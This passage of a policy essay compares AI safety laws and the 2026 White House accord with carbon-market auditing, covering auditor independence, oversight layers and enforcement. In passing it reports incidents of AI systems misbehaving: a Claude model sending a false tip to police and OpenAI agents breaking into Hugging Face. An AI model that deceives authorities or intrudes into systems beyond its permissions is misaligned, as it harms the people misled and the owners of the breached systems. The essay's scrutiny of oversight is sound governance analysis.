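California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework, so they can no longer avoid liability by promising nothing. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

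That is very little compared with the $200 million cost of delay in the earlier illustration. SB 53 probably does more by making breaches easier to discover, through incident reports and whistleblower protections, than by making them expensive. It doesn't require an audit, and a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The European Union has put much larger penalties behind a partly voluntary scheme. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how. Signing is optional, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety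 and security.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that fail to meet their duties under the Act, though breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue (an invented figure), the maximum is $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the $200 million cost of the delay if the Commission is likely to detect the breach and willing to impose the full fine.

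### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill could add outside checking to what California already requires. The 22 July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It defines these developers by their revenue, AI spending and the computing power behind their models.

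Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could pay it, so the auditor would still fear losing a client. Stricter rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether these developers' frameworks and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developers follow them.

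The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. An assessor that stayed quiet to please a client would therefore risk its whole business. But assessors might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in their reports, which would make the serious warnings harder to spot.

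The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That wording closes a gap in some of the companies' own frameworks. A developer couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, so the baseline would not rise with each release.

Other definitions are weaker. Safeguards would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could make almost any risk look acceptable by forecasting large enough benefits. The bill would also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing could escape the law.

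### Preparing the ground for law, or delaying it

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that legislators need existing practices to copy. Nobody had written a safety framework before 2023, and legislators passing a law that year would have had to guess what one should contain. SB 53 adopted a practice that a dozen companies had already tried, and the FRONTIER Act builds on much the same idea. Carbon markets offer some support for this view, since compliance programmes now accept credits from registries that developed in the voluntary market.

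Critics answer that a pledge lets a company look responsible while it fights the rule that would make the pledge binding. The best evidence is the opposition to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it in 2024, only months after promising in Seoul to publish their own safety frameworks. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 became law a year later without the audit requirement. Panizza and colleagues found something similar inside companies, where the option of buying carbon credits seems to have weakened the pressure to cut emissions.

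It is hard to know which effect is larger because nobody can observe the laws that would have passed if the companies had promised nothing. A company's response to a bill is informative, though it may have honest objections to a particular one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, even though the law would expose the company to penalties for breaking promises it had already made. A developer that means to keep its pledges gives up relatively little by supporting a law that requires the same things. If it opposes such a law, it should be able to name the provision that goes beyond what it has promised.

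The threat of legislation can push companies to keep their commitments for a time, because a scandal might lead to stricter rules for all of them. That threat works only while companies believe it. If a bill stalls year after year, they learn that a bad finding is unlikely to produce a law. If a weak law passes, legislators may consider the matter settled. A law that copies a voluntary scheme can also copy its faults. SB 53, for example, still lets developers choose their own thresholds.

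## The White House accord of 2026 tested against the carbon record

The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement to a law like the FRONTIER Act. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It goes further than the joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 by calling for an outside auditor. How much that auditor can achieve depends on details the companies are still settling.

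### What the companies signed

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. The accord is two pages long, and one page holds the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

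By Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
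3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how this might have worked. A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The controls should have flagged the message within days. If they hadn't, the internal team should have asked why, the auditor could have tested whether the repaired monitor would catch a similar message, and the directors would have seen the results.

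The board committee matters because managers can ignore a warning from their own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns for months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A committee might also have ignored the concerns, but it would have heard them from someone other than the managers responsible.

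### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. Deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force, and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its three vice chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

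| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

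(The December list names SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year.)

On this schedule, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could then object to weak standards before the company adopts them. But the auditor could also help write the standards and then have to judge its own work, as carbon auditors do when they verify a project whose design they approved.

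As Stan points out, the audit has no deadline. A company could therefore meet every date on the list before its auditor had examined any model.

### Six questions for the accord

The carbon market's failures suggest six questions to ask of any scheme like this. The table marks a question "answered" if the reported terms settle it, "open" if they settle part of it or leave it to a later document, and "unanswered" if they don't address it.

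| Question | Status | What the reported terms provide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific? | Open | The dates are precise, but the standards for "working" controls are not due until January | Stan |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | Answered | Each company hires its own | Stan |
| What may the auditor see? | Unanswered | The auditor assesses the controls, with no stated right to records, models or staff | Mascellino |
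| Is anything published? | Open | Companies will announce a roadmap, but the auditor reports to the board | Stan, Mascellino |
| Who supervises the auditors? | Unanswered | The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but no body accredits or inspects auditors | Mascellino |
| What follows a bad report? | Open | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem, with no outside penalty if it doesn't | Mascellino, Duball |

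A signed contract shows whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the company's controls are working. If an auditor plants 100 hacking attempts in a company's test logs and the monitoring system catches 70, that company might call it a success, while another might insist on 95. The January standards could set a minimum, but the word "internal" suggests that each company will set its own.

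In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection applies to the auditor's access as well as to the standards. A three-week test of one model through its public interface and a six-month review of internal logs could both count as an external audit. A company that announces only that it has hired an auditor does not tell the public which kind it bought. It could disclose this without risking its secrets by stating the assurance level, for instance on the four-level scale that Brundage's team proposed.

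The only question with a clear answer is who hires the auditor. The company does, an arrangement that caused much trouble in carbon markets because an auditor who displeases the company risks losing a client. The accord's board committee could partly fix this by appointing the auditor and setting its fee, so that managers could not dismiss an auditor for a harsh finding. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the financial auditors of American listed companies have answered to a committee of independent directors that does the same. The company would still be paying, and directors vary in their independence. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

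The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves companies a wide choice. Anthropic might count METR, whose staff had already spent eleven weeks inside the company, and OpenAI might count Goodfire, which it named as an embedded assessor in November. A company could also hire an accounting firm that has never tested a model. All three would satisfy the wording, but they would learn very different things.

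The administration has become more open since the summer. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish another voluntary framework, which lets the government review frontier models, whereas anyone can read the accord and the December deadlines. But no reported term requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or show them to the task force. Confidential reports can still change behaviour, as INPO's do in the nuclear industry because an insurer reads them. Under the accord, no such outsider reads the findings, and the directors who do read them answer to shareholders who may profit from an early release.

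The companies have begun to discuss who might supervise the auditors. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks in September about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine and expel American stockbrokers. Those penalties are effective because brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to the authority, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI body without that backing could still assign auditors and collect their fees, which would handle payment better than the accord does, but it could not stop a member from leaving.

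### After a bad report

Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who use AI for harm. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the clearest power over companies that break public promises.

The omission may not mean much, since Trump announced the commission's chairman as one of the task force's two leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the commission could challenge that specific statement as deceptive. It would have much less to challenge if the company had hired a real auditor but shown the auditor very little.

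The task force can also apply informal pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Two months later it obtained dates for promises that had none. Companies that want government contracts, or fear losing them, have good reason to cooperate. But this pressure depends on what officials currently want. The same administration punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction on military use, so companies can't assume that officials will always favour caution.

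Private lawsuits are another possible consequence. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a California law against unauthorised computer access. The plaintiffs don't need the accord to bring that case, but an audit report could help plaintiffs like them if a court ordered the company to hand it over and it showed that directors had known of the weakness. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer an auditor who writes less down.

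### The case for self-policing, and the critics

The administration argues that government should work with AI companies rather than regulate them, a preference the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that he had seen "tremendous self-policing" and that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The models are complex, but his accord requires an outside auditor to examine them, or at least the controls around them. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a capable team can learn a good deal in a few months if the company gives it access.

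Safety pledges are needed because safety sometimes conflicts with innovation. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons in the same week that Huang said there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

Zuckerberg claimed more modestly that the accord is "a start" and not the only thing the companies will ever do. The White House similarly described the 2023 commitments as a first step towards laws, but Congress is still at an impasse. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this, while Duball writes that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

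Some signatories have supported legislation. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and set out voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, which would require yearly audits. These companies evidently don't regard the accord as enough, though each also has an interest in shaping any law that binds it.

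Outside opinion is divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers are the only way to reduce the risks, because the public bears the costs. He is right about the costs, but "only" goes too far, since voluntary membership of Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents at chemical plants. Those plants, however, bore the costs of their own explosions, whereas the public bears the costs of AI risks.

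### Where the carbon comparison breaks down

The accord differs from the carbon market in several ways that matter, so the market's record is an imperfect basis for judging it.

The most obvious difference is the number of cases. Verra alone has validated more than 2,300 projects, and researchers discovered how badly auditing had gone by comparing dozens of them. Six companies are too few for such a comparison. Suppose three of them accept strict audits and three don't, and over the next year only the three unaudited companies have a serious breach. If three of the six were going to have a breach anyway, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. However well the audits worked, the evidence could never be much stronger than that.

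Having only six companies to check also has advantages. Each company could have its own permanent team of auditors, which nobody could afford for every cookstove project, and journalists can keep track of all six.

Carbon credits, unlike AI companies, are also interchangeable. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a buyer who learns that only half its credits are real can buy twice as many. Verra could at least ask Kariba's owner for replacements. Careful behaviour at five AI developers does not make up for stolen weights at the sixth, and no replacement can undo the theft. An average that would be acceptable for a portfolio of forests could hide a serious failure at one developer.

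Rare disasters make it hard to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence that a developer is careful or that its auditor is competent. In carbon markets, satellite images can show within a few years that a forecast was wrong. AI auditors need some other test of their work, such as planting faults for them to find or having a second team repeat a sample of their checks.

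Finally, AI systems change quickly. A correct report of how much carbon a forest absorbed in 2025 will still be correct in 2030. But if an AI developer releases a new model every eight weeks and an audit takes twelve, the company would replace the audited model before the report was finished. An annual visit, which suits a slow-growing forest, would miss most of what the company did. The accord's internal team could instead check each new model as it appears, and the outside auditor could test that team's work.

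### What still carries over

These differences mainly concern what is being checked. The people doing the checking and those they check face much the same incentives in both fields.

With both AI safety and carbon claims, the party making the claim knows more than outsiders do and profits from being believed, whether or not the claim is true. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. A company benefits just as much from that confidence when its controls don't work, so someone else has to check them.

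Both also pay their auditors. The factory audits in Gujarat and the audits of Enron went wrong under the same arrangement, so the comparison doesn't depend on carbon alone. Forests, chimneys and company accounts are very different things to audit, but in each case the paying client wanted a good report, and it would be surprising if AI models were an exception.

The carbon record is therefore a good guide to who should choose, pay and supervise the accord's auditors and who should see their reports, but a poor guide to how, and how often, the auditors should test a model. The nuclear operators' institute is a better guide on testing, because it repeatedly examines a small number of dangerous organisations and looks at how people run them as well as the machinery.

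### Copying the other carbon market

Joel Christoph draws a different lesson from carbon in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. He thinks AI should copy compliance markets, where a government caps total emissions and polluters trade permits. He compares today's voluntary AI commitments to climate policy before such caps existed, when good intentions left incentives unchanged.

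Christoph's example is the European Union's trading system, which opened in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Christoph doesn't say how much of this fall is due to the cap. Cheaper renewable power, recessions and other climate laws probably contributed. The cap's great advantage over voluntary credits is that officials count actual emissions and nobody has to estimate what they would have been otherwise.

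Legal force alone did not solve that problem. Under a United Nations scheme, factories earned credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23, and those credits still depended on a baseline. Probst and colleagues estimate that about a third of such credits were not real.

For AI, Christoph would cap computing power, which cloud providers already meter and bill. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run, and an independent evaluation of their safeguards would raise or lower how many they need.

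Suppose, using invented figures, that a run requires 100 permits at $1 million each. A developer with strong safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.8 and pays $80 million, while one with weak safeguards gets 1.5 and pays $150 million. The second developer could spend just under $70 million to match the first one's safeguards and still come out ahead. It would save on permits again with every large run, whereas under the accord safety mostly costs money and earns goodwill.

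The scheme's weak point is the evaluation, because a developer gains the same $70 million if a lenient evaluator awards it the lower multiplier without any improvement. The evaluator's independence would therefore matter more than it does now, but Christoph does not explain who would choose or pay the evaluators. He relies on random audits and escalating penalties. If an audit had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false evaluation worth $70 million, the penalty would have to exceed $700 million to deter cheating.

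Christoph also acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm, that developers might split a large run into pieces below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. A more basic difficulty is that a cap suits damage that adds up tonne by tonne, as it does with carbon emissions. Halving total computing doesn't help much if one of the permitted runs produces a model that causes a disaster.

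A cap also needs a regulator that can refuse permits, which would require legislation, so it could not replace the accord while Trump opposes a federal law. The metering could be useful sooner. Suppose a company's data centres record 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and its listed models, experiments and customers account for 85 million. An auditor under the accord could ask what used the other 15 million, and might find an unlisted model. Managers could still disguise a secret run as customer traffic, but they would have to falsify records, which is much riskier than leaving a model off the list.
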